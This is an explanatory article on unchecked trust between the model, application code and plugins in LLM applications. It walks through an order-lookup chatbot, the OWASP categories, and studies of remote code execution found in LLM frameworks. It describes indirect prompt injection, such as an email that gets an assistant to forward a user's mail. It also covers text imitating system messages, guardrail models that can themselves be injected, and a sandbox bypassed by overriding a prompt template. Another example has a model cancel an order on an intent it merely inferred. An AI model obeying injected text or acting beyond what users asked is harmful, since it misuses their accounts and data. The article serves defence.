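# Unchecked trust between model, API layer and plugins in LLM applications

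## The layers of an LLM application and what each assumes about the others

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. To make one useful in a shop or an office, developers build an application around it in layers: a page where people type, code that prepares the model's input, a connection to the company that hosts the model, and programs that fetch data or carry out actions when the model's output calls for them. At most handovers between layers, the receiving layer could check the data it gets. Often it acts on the data without checking because its developer assumed that another layer had already done so, which is called unchecked trust. An attacker who finds such a gap can send harmful data through several working layers without any check stopping it.

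The problem is occasionally called "vertical naivety". The security literature mainly calls it "improper output handling" or "insecure plugin design", terms from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Developers make the assumptions about other layers, and these assumptions appear in the code as missing checks.

### One request, step by step

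In a hypothetical online shop, a chatbot looks up orders. A signed-in customer asks where order 10482 is, and the browser sends the question with the session cookie that identifies the customer. The chat page accepts free text, so it can limit the length but has no list of permitted questions to check the text against. It leaves anything that depends on meaning to later layers.

The shop's application code receives the message and the cookie and looks up the session, which identifies the customer. It then assembles the prompt, a single text containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the new message and a description of the available tools. The only tool here is `get_order`. Its schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted arguments, allows only `order_id`, which must be a five-digit whole number. The developer may also add an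 instruction to discuss only the customer's own orders, and count on the model to follow it. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, an article by NCC Group, a security consultancy that tests such systems, treats this kind of instruction as closer to a suggestion, because nothing in a model's architecture separates instructions from data.

Next the application sends the prompt to the model API, which an outside provider usually runs. The API checks the format and size of the request and the key that identifies the shop. The provider does not know who the customer is or which orders are theirs, so it has to leave those checks to the shop.

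The model now produces a tool call, which is structured output that names a function and its arguments. Here the function is `get_order` and the argument is the order number, 10482. The model has no record of who bought what, so it could not check ownership even if the prompt told it to. According to *Web LLM attacks*, a training page from the web-security toolmaker PortSwigger, the client (here the shop's application code) then runs the function with the model's arguments, appends the result to the conversation as a new message, and calls the model again. The user may not know this is happening.

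Before running the function, the application code checks the tool call against the schema, finds a five-digit number, and passes it to the plugin, the external code behind the tool. The plugin puts the number into a database query, after checking its type again if the plugin's author was careful. The plugin doesn't receive the customer's identity, because the schema has no field for it, and its author may well assume that the calling code has already checked who may see what. The database checks that the query is well formed and that the account running it may read the orders table. That account belongs to the plugin and can read every row, because the plugin serves every customer.

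The row comes back with a status, an address and a free-text delivery note, and the model uses it to write a reply. The application turns the reply into HTML, and the browser displays it. Browsers run the scripts and load the images in a page. By default they cannot distinguish the developers' markup from the model's, so they depend on the server to make any active content harmless before sending it.

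Each layer in this chain checks the information available to it, but the most important information, who is making the request, is no longer available after the second step.

### A valid tool call for someone else's order

Suppose the same customer asks about order 10483, which belongs to a stranger. The model produces the same tool call with the last digit changed. The call satisfies its schema because the order number is a five-digit integer. The plugin runs the query, the database returns the row, and the reply contains the stranger's address. This happens without anyone tricking the model, and every component works as its developer intended.

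Validation checks that data has an allowed form and value before it is used. Authorization checks that the person on whose behalf a request is made may perform it. The shop needs both, but the schema check only validates the arguments of the call. A schema that is the same for every customer cannot check whether a particular user may see an order, however strict it is, because the user is not one of its inputs. If the shop has 50,000 orders on file and this customer placed three of them, the schema accepts requests for all 50,000, including the 49,997 that belong to other people.

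The application could, however, write a fresh schema for each session, with the customer's three order numbers as the only permitted values. Checking against that schema amounts to authorization, as long as application code makes the comparison rather than the model.

A simpler remedy is to keep the model from handling the customer's identity at all. NCC Group advises that the backend should look up the user ID and pass it directly to the function. The plugin then searches for an order that matches both the number and the customer, so the request for order 10483 returns nothing. Adding a `customer_id` field to the schema instead would not help, because the model would fill in that field too, from a conversation that the customer controls.

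It also matters where an application checks permissions. If developers write a separate check for each dangerous function, they will eventually forget one, and anybody will be able to run that function. NCC Group prefers that every function call use the user's own session token, as an ordinary browser request would, so that the call is refused if a developer forgets a step. PortSwigger gives much the same advice: users can in effect call any API that the model can call, so developers should treat those APIs as public and put access control in the application that receives the call. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* includes an example almost identical to the order-lookup flaw, in which an extension meant to read one user's documents connects through an account with access to everybody's. The agreement is reassuring, but this is all design advice from practitioners, and none of the three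 sources measures how often real applications get it wrong.

### Downward trust

The plugin, the database and the browser all act on the model's output. This is downward trust, where "down" means away from the model. To trace it, security engineers look for a source, where attacker-influenced data enters, and a sink, an operation that can do harm with that data, such as a query or a command. In the shop, the chat box is a source and the database query is a sink, with the model in between. Since whoever writes the prompt can steer the output, OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* compares passing it on unchecked to giving users indirect access to extra functions.

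The same entry lists a system shell, a browser, a database query, a file path and an email template as the usual sinks. Text that is harmless in one sink can be dangerous in another. A fragment of script does nothing as a value in a database but runs in a web page, while a stray quotation mark that is harmless on the page can end a value early in a carelessly built query, so that the database executes the rest as a command. The application therefore has to check the output at the sink, or at least at a point where the next sink is known. OWASP recommends parameterized queries for databases, which send the values separately from the command, and output encoding for browsers, which makes markup appear on the page as plain characters.

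So a filter at the model API cannot do this job in general, because the provider does not know where the shop will send the text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) makes a related point about privilege: a string that is harmless in a sandboxed chatbot can be dangerous when the model can write to a database.

How much harm a missing check can do depends a good deal on the tool's design. `get_order` takes one number. If the developer wants a more flexible search and lets the tool accept a filter written in the database's own query language, the model, and anyone who can steer it, writes part of the query. OWASP's *LLM07*, the entry on insecure plugin design in the 2023–24 list, includes this design among its examples, along with plugins that take all their parameters in a single text field. One reason it gives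 for such designs is that a model can take in only so much text at once, which makes free-text inputs without type checking attractive to developers. Narrow tools are safer but can still be exploited. PortSwigger describes an API that accepts only a filename, which an attacker may still be able to use to reach files outside the intended folder.

MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weakness types, covers products that do not sufficiently validate a generative model's output. It suggests that this check may be missing because developers rely on input filters and the model's own training, believing these work better than they do. This is a working group's judgement and is not based on a survey, but it fits the shop's developer fairly well.

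### Upward trust

Upward trust is the reverse case, in which the model acts on tool results, retrieved text, or messages that supposedly come from another component. For example, a customer wrote the delivery note in the order row, and the application pastes it into the model's input beside the developer's instructions. If the note contains an instruction, the model may follow it.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it and indirect when it arrives in retrieved content or tool results. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish it from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. An injection can be used to jailbreak a model, but it can also be used to steal data or misuse a tool.

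The note has little effect if the customer who wrote it is the only person who queries that order. But if the shop's staff use the same chatbot with wider permissions, the note crosses a trust boundary, a point where data passes between components that differ in privilege or in who can influence them. The customer's message crosses another when it enters the prompt, and the tool call crosses a third when it passes from the model to a plugin that can read every order.

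PortSwigger illustrates the indirect form with an email assistant. A user asks for a summary of the latest message, which comes from an outsider and contains a request to forward all the user's mail to a third person. The model then outputs a call to the tool that creates forwarding rules. The authorization check that would have stopped the request for order 10483 does not stop this call, because the user is entitled to forward their own mail and the call arrives under their session. The session token identifies the account but not who wanted the action. Security researchers call such an assistant a confused deputy, a component tricked into using its legitimate privileges for someone who lacks them. Attacks of this kind have worked against commercial products.

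An attacker can also disguise the instruction as text from another layer. PortSwigger describes text in an email that imitates a system message, and text that imitates the user's next reply so that the original task appears finished. The disguise can work because the model receives everything as one stretch of text. NCC Group holds that all modern models are susceptible to confusing attacker-controlled data with the developer's instructions, while PortSwigger allows that a well-integrated model can learn to ignore instructions in a web page or email, but lists ways around that. Neither guide reports success rates, so measuring how much the two positions differ in practice would require experiments on particular models.

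NCC Group proposes a pessimistic design rule that treats a model as only as trustworthy as the author of the least trusted text in its prompt. If the shop's prompt combines the developer's instructions, the customer's question and a few public product reviews, the model's output should be trusted no more than an anonymous reviewer, which for security purposes means not at all. This low trust also carries over. When a malicious review leads the model to write an instruction into its summary, the summary stays in the conversation history and affects later turns, and a second model that reads it is no more trustworthy than the first.

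Least privilege is an old principle that gives a component only the access its task requires. Applying it to the shop's plugin is familiar work, such as using an account that can read orders but not alter them. For the model, NCC Group wants the privileges to change while the application runs, so that the application withdraws sensitive tools once untrusted text enters the prompt. A chatbot that has just read product reviews could then not change a delivery address in the same conversation, and a shop might well decide that this defeats the purpose of having a chatbot. Where separation is impractical, the fallback is to have the user confirm each change through a button that the model does not operate. This does not stop an injected instruction that only makes the model look things up, because a lookup changes nothing and so triggers no confirmation.

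### The names in the literature

These problems fall under several OWASP categories. Downward trust falls mostly under output handling and plugin design, and upward trust under prompt injection. The missing ownership check in the order lookup falls under excessive agency, OWASP's term for damage made possible by giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. OWASP has also changed the categories' names and numbers between editions.

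| 2023–24 list | 2025 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
| LLM02 Insecure Output Handling | LLM05 Improper Output Handling | LLM10 Improper Output Handling |
| LLM07 Insecure Plugin Design | no separate entry | no separate entry |
| LLM08 Excessive Agency | LLM06 Excessive Agency | LLM03 Excessive Agency |
| no entry | LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure |

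The first change is only in name, since OWASP's *LLM02* and its 2025 successor open with the same definition apart from the title. The 2025 list has no plugin entry, but much of the old entry's content appears under excessive agency, which refers to "extensions" and notes that vendors also call them tools, skills or plugins. When OWASP (2024) announced the new list, it explained that it had expanded excessive agency because applications were giving models more autonomy, and it did not mention the plugin entry. The old entry explicitly warned that a plugin with poor access control may "blindly trust other plugins" and assume that the end user supplied its inputs, which is as close as OWASP's lists come to describing unchecked trust. The 2025 entry on excessive agency is less direct, though it includes a compromised extension among the possible triggers.

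Outside OWASP, the nearest term is "unvalidated trust", from the title of *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a paper on what its subtitle calls cross-stage vulnerabilities in LLM architectures. A longer variant, "unvalidated trust inheritance", emphasizes that a later stage takes over the trust given to an earlier one and does no check of its own. NCC Group describes much the same thing when it writes that trust flows downstream.

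The current OWASP list, from August 2026, is the first to use incident data, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). A vote among practitioners counts for 75% of the ranking, and 6,639 recorded incidents count for the rest. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, although its scope grew. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, reports that the entry now also covers terminals that act on control codes in model output and programs that automatically fetch links in that output. The fall is weak evidence that the flaw has become rarer, because ranks are relative and this one is based mostly on opinion.

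Prompt injection kept first place despite few recorded incidents. OWASP attributes the low count to teams' defensive efforts. That may be right, but classification could also contribute. MITRE observes that many vulnerabilities reported as prompt injection look like ordinary injection flaws in which the input comes from a model.

The 2026 edition also makes a distinction that earlier editions did not. Help Net Security reports that it covers the model as a component inside an application, while a separate OWASP list for agents covers the risks of a model that acts, with tools to call and memory between sessions. The order-lookup chatbot has one tool and no lasting memory, so it is not obvious which list applies to it.

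## How unchecked trust differs from a classic software exploit

A classic exploit attacks an identifiable defect in one piece of software, and a programmer can usually fix that defect in the code. The shop's chatbot, by contrast, gave a customer a stranger's address even though every component worked as its developer intended. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. Some see familiar flaws that attackers now reach through a model, while others argue that the usual fixes have no equivalent once a model is involved.

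### Following tainted data

Taint analysis is a standard way to look for missing checks in source code. An analyst, or more often a tool, marks all data from a source as tainted and follows it through the program. Copying or combining tainted data spreads the taint, and an adequate check for the sink removes it. If tainted data can reach a sink without passing such a check, the program has a flaw. Researchers have looked for these "taint-style" flaws in C programs, operating-system kernels, web applications and firmware, according to *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), a paper on programs that offer tools to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

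The tool also needs a dataflow summary for each function, which describes which inputs can affect the output. For example, a function that returns the first five characters of a text passes taint on, but one that ignores its input and returns today's date does not. A person can write the summary by reading the function's code.

A call to a model has no code to read in this sense. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, write the call as *o* = *M*(*T*[*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ]), where *T* is the prompt template, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the values that the application inserts into it, *M* is the model and *o* is the output. In the shop, these values include the customer's message and the delivery note. The output is tainted if at least one tainted value can influence it, but it is hard to know which values can. The model may copy a value word for word, paraphrase it, reduce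 it to a yes or no, or ignore it, and it may treat the same value differently in another prompt. Nobody can list all the possible outputs to confirm that each is safe for the database.

Established analysis tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep do not mark a model's output as a source, so they miss any data flow that passes through the model. The cautious alternative is to treat every output as tainted. Xu and colleagues tried this on 353 pairs of one prompt value and one sink, taken from 62 Python files. Three reviewers had judged that in 110 of the pairs, an attacker who controlled the value could reach the sink. Treating everything as tainted found all 110 but also raised 243 false alarms, so only 31.2% of the warnings were correct.

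The paper's own method does better. It assigns each value one or more of 25 categories describing what a model did with it, and drops the value only if every assigned category means that it left no trace in the output. A second model then traces the surrounding code. Depending on which second model was used, the method found 88% to 94% of the real flows, and 70% to 74% of its warnings were right. The paper's error analysis lists 17 missed flows and 17 false alarms, which matches none of these results, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

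The categories also describe the model's outputs for ordinary values, which an attacker would not supply. The reviewers judged that an attacker could still reach the sink in four of the 30 pairs in which the model appeared to ignore the value.

### Instructions and data in one channel

The model's input also lacks the separation between instructions and data that most other software relies on. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as *F*(*p*‖*d*), where the model *F* receives the developer's prompt *p* and the outside data *d* joined end to end. Putting markers around the data does not restore the separation, because the model processes the markers as more text.

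A database's parser uses SQL's grammar to distinguish commands from values. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The paper cites measurements in which neither prompting nor further training reliably produced a usable boundary between instructions and data.

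This weakens some input checks that work well elsewhere. A web developer can escape special characters in a form field so that a parser treats them as plain text. A model interprets its input more loosely. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a study published by NCC Group, warns that attackers may be able to get false values past a model even through properly sanitized fields, because the model may overlook syntax errors that a parser would reject.

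The single channel also complicates taint analysis. In ordinary code, tainted data often changes only the value that reaches a sink, while the program's logic decides which sink receives it. In an LLM application, an instruction in a delivery note can change which tool the model calls, so an analyst has to consider every sink the model can reach through its tools, including those unrelated to delivery notes.

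### A comparison with SQL injection

Suppose the shop also has an older order-search page from a software package that many shops use. The page's code pastes whatever the customer types into the text of a database query, so a stray quotation mark can turn the rest of the input into a command. This flaw, called SQL injection, has been around for nearly 30 years and can let an attacker extract or alter a whole database through one harmless-looking field. The table compares it with the chatbot's order lookup, in which the plugin returns any order whose number it receives.

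| | SQL injection in the search page | Unchecked trust in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the defect? | In the line that pastes the text into the query | Between the application code and the plugin, whose developers each left the ownership check to the other |
| Does each component meet its own specification? | No, because the page should treat the text as a value | Yes, as each developer understood it |
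| Does a signature or version number identify it? | The package's version number usually does | Rarely, because the flaw depends on how this shop combined its parts |
| What does a patch change? | The line that builds the query | Which layer passes on the customer's identity, and which layer checks it |

The contrast is less sharp in practice. One could call the flaw an ordinary defect, an error in the plugin's specification that its author should fix. Applications built on models are also often repaired with ordinary code changes. Xu and colleagues reviewed every closed prompt-injection report for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and found patches in the project's code history for the six flaws they could still reproduce.

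The same exercise shows why a version number is not enough to establish whether an installation is exploitable. The researchers tried to reproduce each report with two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Six attacks still worked. The vulnerable code had not changed, and the researchers attributed the other failures to the models' safety training. In one of the six, an attacker's message runs as a system command only if the model turns it into a tool call. Whether an installation is exploitable can therefore depend on which model its owner has connected, and switching models could reopen the flaw even if the application stays the same.

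Signatures of the attack text don't help much either. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) observes that an exploit developer describes a buffer overflow, which writes past the end of a memory area, by its parts, but describes a prompt injection by quoting it. Two injections can use the same technique without sharing a word, so a filter that looks for one will miss the other. The request for order 10483 contains no attack text to filter, because an honest customer would ask the same question about their own order.

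### Hardy's compiler

Flaws without a defective component are much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Its customers ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

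Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could reject output files outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject output files in its own directory, but someone with legitimate access might want the output there. Protecting only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have to update the list of protected files whenever the company added one. The output code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but in Hardy's account it became wrong later, when the company granted the permission.

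He traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It wrote debugging output on the customer's authority and statistics on its own, but it could not indicate to the operating system which authority applied to a given request. He favored solving this with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and permit access to it. The customer would supply a capability instead of a file name, and a customer with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

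The shop's plugin closely resembles the compiler. The order number corresponds to the file name, and the database account that can read every order corresponds to the compiler's permission. NCC Group's two remedies both make each lookup depend on the customer's authority. The first passes the customer's identity from the backend, and the second uses the customer's own session. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a 2025 talk on NCC Group's work, Brauchler calls these "pinning" and "proxying".

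### What a parameterized query protects

Parameterized queries are the standard remedy for SQL injection. The shop's programmer writes the query in advance and leaves gaps for the values:

`SELECT status, address FROM orders WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?`

The structure of this query is fixed before the database fills in the values. Whatever they contain, the database only compares them with the entries in two columns, so a value with a stray quotation mark fails to match. This remedy works just as well when a model supplies the order number, provided the application still takes the customer's identity from the session.

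Suppose the shop wants the chatbot to answer questions such as how much a customer spent on shoes last year. The developer cannot foresee every question, so they let the model write the query. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes how this works in LangChain, a framework for building applications on models. LangChain gives the model a template to complete, extracts the SQL from the answer and runs it on the database. An attacker doesn't need to know SQL, because the model can translate a plain request for other people's data into a working query.

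Parameterization does not help here, because it protects a fixed query from the values inserted into it, and now the model writes the query itself. The developer could require the model to write queries with placeholders and supply the values separately, so that the values could not alter the query. But the model could still leave out the condition on `customer_id` or read from a different table. The result would be valid SQL, and the database would run it just as it would run a query written by the shop's programmer.

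The developer can still limit what any query can do. A database account that can read only the signed-in customer's rows will not return another customer's order, whatever query the model writes. This is authorization rather than validation, and it takes more work than adding a missing check. The developer could also write twenty fixed queries and let the model choose among them, which restores the protection but leaves the chatbot unable to answer questions those queries don't cover.

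The results of Xu and colleagues fit this distinction between writing a structure and filling in a value. The reviewers judged that an attacker could reach the sink in 52 of the 61 pairs in which the model wrote program code from the value, 43 of the 100 in which it slotted the value into a template, and none of the 11 in which it wrote a general summary. The numbers are small, but the form of the output seems to be a useful guide to where developers should look first.

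### Adding up layers of checks

Developers often respond to unreliable checks by adding more of them. Suppose an application has three checks, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, then of 10,000 attacks, 1,000 get past the first check, 100 get past the second and 10 (0.1%) get past the third.

If the developers of the second and third checks rely on the first and accept whatever it lets pass, all 1,000 attacks that get past the first check, 10% of the total, reach the end. The application still has three layers, and each layer's documentation may describe a check, but the second and third stop nothing. In this extreme case of unchecked trust, a hundred times as many attacks get through as would if the checks were independent.

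Most real cases are likely to fall between these figures. The general rule is

P(all three miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed) × P(third misses, given that the first two missed).

Each factor is 0.1 if the checks are independent, while the last two are 1 under complete reliance. If the checks work separately but tend to miss the same attacks, the last two factors are between 0.1 and 1. For example, 1,000 of the 10,000 attacks might be so well disguised that each check misses 80% of them, while each check misses only 200 of the other 9,000.

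| | Attacks | Left after first check | Left after second | Left after third |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Well disguised | 1,000 | 800 | 640 | 512 |
| Others | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 644 | 512 |

Each of these checks still misses 10% of attacks when tested alone. Together they let through 5.1%, about fifty times the 0.1% that independent checks would let through. The combined rate can't exceed 10%, because an attack must get past the first check to succeed. It could fall below 0.1% if one check tended to catch what another missed.

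Checks seem unlikely to have opposite weaknesses when several of them are language models. Narisetty and colleagues note that a guardrail model, which screens text for injections, is also open to injection. Brauchler raises the same problem about "watchdog" models, which an attacker can address in the same text as the main model. Neither source measures how often these models miss the same attacks. A check that does not interpret the text should share fewer of their misses. For example, the condition on `customer_id` compares two numbers, so disguising an injection in the customer's message does not affect the result.

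The calculation also treats each attack as a single attempt, but an attacker can usually try again. Narisetty and colleagues report Anthropic's figures for indirect injection against Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. With independent attempts, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Correlation between attempts lowered the success rate, presumably because some situations resisted every attempt, but it is still hard to call a system secure when a hundred attempts succeed in 63% of cases.

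### The case for ordinary injection

Rich Harang, a security architect at NVIDIA, concludes in *Practical LLM Security* (2024), a talk on a year of testing applications, that "the problems are the same, the attack surface is (somewhat) new." His team found plugins that ran model-written code, plugins vulnerable to SQL injection, and others that could fetch addresses they should not have been able to access. Developers know how to deal with all of these. Harang advises them to restrict what plugins may do, accept only fixed parameters, and design everything that receives model output as if it faced the open internet.

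The talk is from 2024 and deals largely with systems that retrieve documents, but later work supports it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian go through eight classes of web attack and conclude that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a database, browser or command tool that was already unsafe, rather than creating the flaw itself. They had documented examples for five classes and constructed examples for the other three by analogy. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches each of OWASP's ten risks from 2025 to an older class of web weakness, and only misinformation has no direct counterpart in MITRE's catalogue. This matching is weaker evidence than it looks, because the entries for prompt injection include one that MITRE created for language models.

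The history of earlier exploits also supports this view. Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting (running an attacker's script in another person's browser). In each case, the program lets data control what it does. Developers overcame SQL injection by changing how programs build queries, not by getting better at recognizing malicious ones. They contained cross-site scripting mainly by encoding output and restricting where scripts may come from.

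This is persuasive for downward trust. If the shop encodes the model's reply before displaying it, a script in the reply will not run, however the attacker got the model to write it. But the same practices do little to stop a well-formed action that the user never wanted. PortSwigger's email assistant could check every argument of its forwarding tool and still forward the user's mail to a stranger. The harm may not involve a dangerous sink either. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a job site on which an attacker adds a record that makes the chatbot tell later visitors that there are no vacancies. The database works as designed, and the page displays plain text.

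According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), SQL injection usually affects only the database, whereas the effects of prompt injection depend on the application's tools and privileges. This is a difference of degree, since SQL injection sometimes lets an attacker run code on the database server.

The comparison with SQL injection also leaves out authorization. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that web developers who had adopted parameterized queries still had to get logins, sessions and access control right. A model immune to injection would still request order 10483 for the wrong customer. Harang could fairly reply that access control is known practice too, and developers only have to apply it.

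### The case for a deputy that stays confusable

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. Parameterized queries solve SQL injection at its root, but a language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can train the model to prioritize some passages or mark others as data, but the underlying technology has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

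He prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A comparison with Hardy's compiler helps explain "inherently". One part of the compiler's code wrote statistics and another wrote debugging output, so a programmer could identify exactly which authority each operation should use; the system only lacked a way to express it. A model has no such parts. The tool call that forwards the mail looks the same whether the user or an outsider's email prompted it, and asking the model which one did wouldn't help, because its answer would depend on the same text. A capability would not solve the problem either, since the assistant legitimately holds the user's permission to forward mail.

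David C concludes that developers should expect some risk to remain and should limit the damage it can cause. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate this risk may not be a good use for a language model. He also fears a repeat of the SQL injection attacks that peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults.

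Others are more hopeful and argue that the missing separation can be built outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, draw on principles from the 1970s. In their design, ordinary code tracks where each piece of text came from, and a fixed policy determines before each tool call whether text from that origin may lead to that action. Brauchler's "datatype gating" is closer to a parameterized query. One model reads the untrusted text and may pass on only a number or a choice from a list, while a second model with access to sensitive tools never sees the text. In his example, the first model reads product reviews and returns the identifier of a raincoat. A malicious review could still influence which raincoat it picks, but could not make the second model delete an account.

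Parameterization therefore has a partial equivalent for tasks in which the application can reduce outside text to a few allowed values. An email summary can't be reduced this way, and neither can most of the work people want an assistant to do. Tracking origins can also fail, because a user may paste an attacker's text into the chat, and the application will then label it as the user's own. David C also recommends safeguards in ordinary code that constrain what the system can do, so both sides give much the same practical advice. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much risk those safeguards leave, which needs to be tested by experiment.

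### The case for inferred intent

A third view is that injection is too narrow a starting point. Dominik Schwarz, an independent researcher, argues in *Unvalidated Trust* that conventional security assumes a system executes exactly what someone wrote. A model instead infers what the writer probably meant, and later components may treat that inference as if someone had authorized it. Schwarz thinks the important question is when the inferred intent "start[s] to function as authority".

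Unchecked trust can cause damage even in a harmless conversation. For example, a customer writes to a shop that a jacket is too small and will probably have to go back. The model interprets this as a return request and calls a tool that cancels the order and books a courier. The message contained no command, from the customer or anyone else. Validation and authorization both succeed because the tool call satisfies its schema, the customer is entitled to return the jacket, and the call arrives under the correct session. The customer loses the order after only considering a return.

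An attacker can use the same mechanism without writing anything that looks like an instruction. Schwarz describes models that reconstruct a plan from indirect hints, and pipelines in which one stage decodes disguised text and the next treats the result as already approved. A filter that looks for forbidden strings or explicit commands misses these attacks. He also warns that developers tend to regard text extracted from an image as neutral, when it is as untrusted as the image. Taint analysis can represent some of this, because decoding does not remove taint, but it tracks where data came from, not whether the user meant what the model inferred.

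A sceptic would answer that an inference harms nobody until some component acts on it, so the problem is still a confused deputy and the remedy is still to check before acting. Schwarz's remedies are consistent with this, since they apply established principles at more places. He wants applications to record where each piece of text came from, treat decoded text as untrusted, and check a plan again before it reaches a tool or the model's memory. His evidence consists of model responses that he did not connect to tools or execute, so it concerns how models interpret text and does not show how often an application would have done damage.

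The jacket is still an awkward case for the sceptic, because all the usual checks before the action had passed. The shop would need to use a button the model does not operate to ask the customer whether to cancel the order. That would stop both the misunderstanding and an injected request for the same return, provided the customer reads the question before clicking.

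## What source-code studies of frameworks, plugins and tool servers found

Design guides describe what a missing check looks like but not how often developers leave one out, so researchers have searched published code to find out. Most of their studies concern downward trust. In these, researchers trace backwards from sinks to see whether text from a model can reach them unchecked. A path found this way is only a suspected flaw, so the value of each study depends on how many suspected flaws the researchers confirmed and how they confirmed them.

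### Tracing calls through frameworks

By 2023, several popular frameworks offered functions for answering questions about a table of data. A user uploads a spreadsheet and asks, for example, which month had the highest sales. The framework inserts the question into a prompt template, the model generates a short Python program, and the framework runs that program on the application's server. If nothing checks or confines the program, anyone who can steer the model can run their own code on the server, which is called remote code execution (RCE).

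Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, built a tool called LLMSmith to find framework functions that can lead to code execution. It starts from a sink such as Python's `exec`, which runs whatever code it receives, and searches the framework's files for that name. It maps the calls inside the matching files to find which functions call the sink, then repeats the search for each caller. The search ends when it reaches an entry point, a function that application developers call directly, or finds no more callers. In LangChain, one chain of calls runs from an entry point for questions about CSV files, through a similar one for data tables, to a tool that executes Python.

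LLMSmith is fast because it skips irrelevant files. PyCG, a general-purpose tool, had produced no result after a day on LangChain's roughly 1,600 Python files. But LLMSmith only establishes that one function can call another. It does no taint analysis, so it cannot determine whether an attacker's text would pass along the chain of calls. The researchers checked this by hand, reading each chain and trying to exploit it on their own machines.

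LLMSmith found 51 chains in 11 frameworks, and 44 of them led to arbitrary code execution. The paper gives two false-positive rates. The lower rate, 2.0%, corresponds to one chain that the tool had pieced together wrongly. The higher rate, 13.7%, corresponds to all seven chains that did not lead to arbitrary code execution, including those where an attacker could not control the sink's input or the code ran in an isolated container.

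From these chains Liu, Deng and colleagues counted 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed RCE, and one let an attacker read and write files. Developers confirmed 17. The vulnerabilities were in ten frameworks. The abstract gives 11, but the detailed results list none for Auto-GPT, which ran generated code in a container. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 with a prompt. The other three needed a crafted file or a direct request to the framework's API, and have little to do with trust in a model.

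For 11 of the 20, the researchers say only that the framework executes code without checking it. PandasAI and LlamaIndex did have protections, but the researchers bypassed them, so checking only whether protections existed would have missed both flaws. PandasAI ran the code in a custom sandbox that permitted only certain keywords and functions. The researchers bypassed it by combining text that overrode the prompt template with code that escaped through Python's built-in features. LlamaIndex had fixed its flaw after an earlier report, but the researchers got around the fix through a third-party library.

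### Trying the flaws on live applications

A vulnerable function does harm only when an application uses it, so the researchers searched the code-hosting site GitHub for six of the vulnerable functions and found 453 repositories. Links in the repositories' documentation led to 65 hosted applications. The researchers discarded those that were broken, closed to outsiders or free of the vulnerable functions, which left 24. They then added 27 applications without available source code, found mostly through keyword searches in app directories.

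A model asked to run a program may invent a plausible result, so a correct-looking answer from one of these 51 applications did not prove that any code had run. After trying a simple sum, the researchers therefore set three tasks that a model can hardly do unaided, such as computing the hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of a random string. Twenty applications got at least two right. Next, the researchers prompted for a harmless system command. If that failed, they added text meant to override the developer's instructions, or code meant to escape a sandbox. They then tested whether the server could contact an outside machine, and finally whether it would download and run a script that gave them lasting control.

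Attacks succeeded against 17 applications, 16 through remote code execution (RCE) and one through SQL injection. Seven of the 16 RCE attacks needed no tricks. In 14 applications, an attacker could have taken lasting control of the server, including four where they would have had full administrator rights.

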